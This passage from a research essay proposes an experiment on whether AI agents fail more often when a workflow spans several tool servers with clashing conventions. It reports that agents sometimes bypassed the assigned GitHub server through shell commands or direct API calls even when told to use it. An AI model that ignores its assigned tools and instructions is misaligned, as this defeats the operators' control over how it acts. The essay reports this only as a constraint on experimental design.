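A third objection is that agents fail mostly for other reasons, such as the problems of understanding, stopping and synthesis that dominated in MCP-Atlas. That limits how many failures crossing between toolkits could explain, but does not rule it out as a cause. The categories can also hide its effect, since an agent that combines two results wrongly may have done so because it misread a unit. In LiveMCP-101, the most common errors were well-formed arguments with the wrong content, including wrong identifiers. These affected 16% to 25% of tasks even for strong models, but Yin and colleagues did not report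 separately on values that had crossed between servers.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A direct test would give agents the same workflow and functions, once as a single consistent toolkit and once as three toolkits with different conventions. For the homework task, the single toolkit would use one ID number per student, one time zone and one grading scale. In the other version, the mail toolkit would identify students by email address, the testing toolkit would report scores as percentages, and the gradebook would require its own student numbers and scores out of ten.

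Comparing only these two versions would not show whether a difference came from the division into toolkits or from the conventions. Testing two more versions would separate these two causes.

| Version | Toolkits | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| A | One | Consistent |
| B | One | Different |
| C | Three | Consistent |
| D | Three | Different |

All four versions need the same request, starting records, model, harness, number of visible functions and minimum number of calls. Matching an address to a student number would normally add a lookup to B and D, so A and C should require the same lookup for another purpose, such as checking that the student is still enrolled. The researchers should not adjust for the number of calls an agent actually makes, because the mismatch may cause extra calls.

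Agents may also avoid the toolkits altogether. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) describes 21 runs with a GitHub MCP server attached. In six, the agent completed the task entirely through shell commands, and in four it queried GitHub's web API directly. Telling agents to use the assigned interface made little difference. The experiment should therefore block other routes to the records and log every call. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends leaving a task out of such a comparison if agents can complete it without the component being tested. A pilot could identify these tasks before the main runs so that researchers can remove them from all four versions.

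A simple comparison needs about 1,100 independent runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 75%. Sixty workflows with 20 runs each would give 1,200, though runs of the same workflow are not fully independent. Anand and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by using the same random seeds in every condition and treating each matched set as one unit. Here the unit would be the workflow. Scripts should check the complete final state. The 20 runs per workflow would also allow the versions to be compared on pass^k.

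The researchers should decide in advance how large a difference matters, for example five percentage points. A clear loss of at least that size from A to D, across several strong models and with the extra errors occurring where values pass between toolkits, would support a boundary effect. A difference whose whole margin of error lay within five points would count against a boundary effect large enough to matter in practice. Failing to find a significant difference would not be enough to rule one out, because a small experiment could miss a real effect.

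Versions B and C would show what to fix. If B did as badly as D while C matched A, inconsistent conventions would be the cause, and a developer could fix them without merging toolkits. If C also did worse than A, splitting the tools across toolkits would hurt performance even when all formats were consistent. Testing permissions and transactions would require a second round, in which one account lacks access to some records or the last booking fails after the others have gone through.
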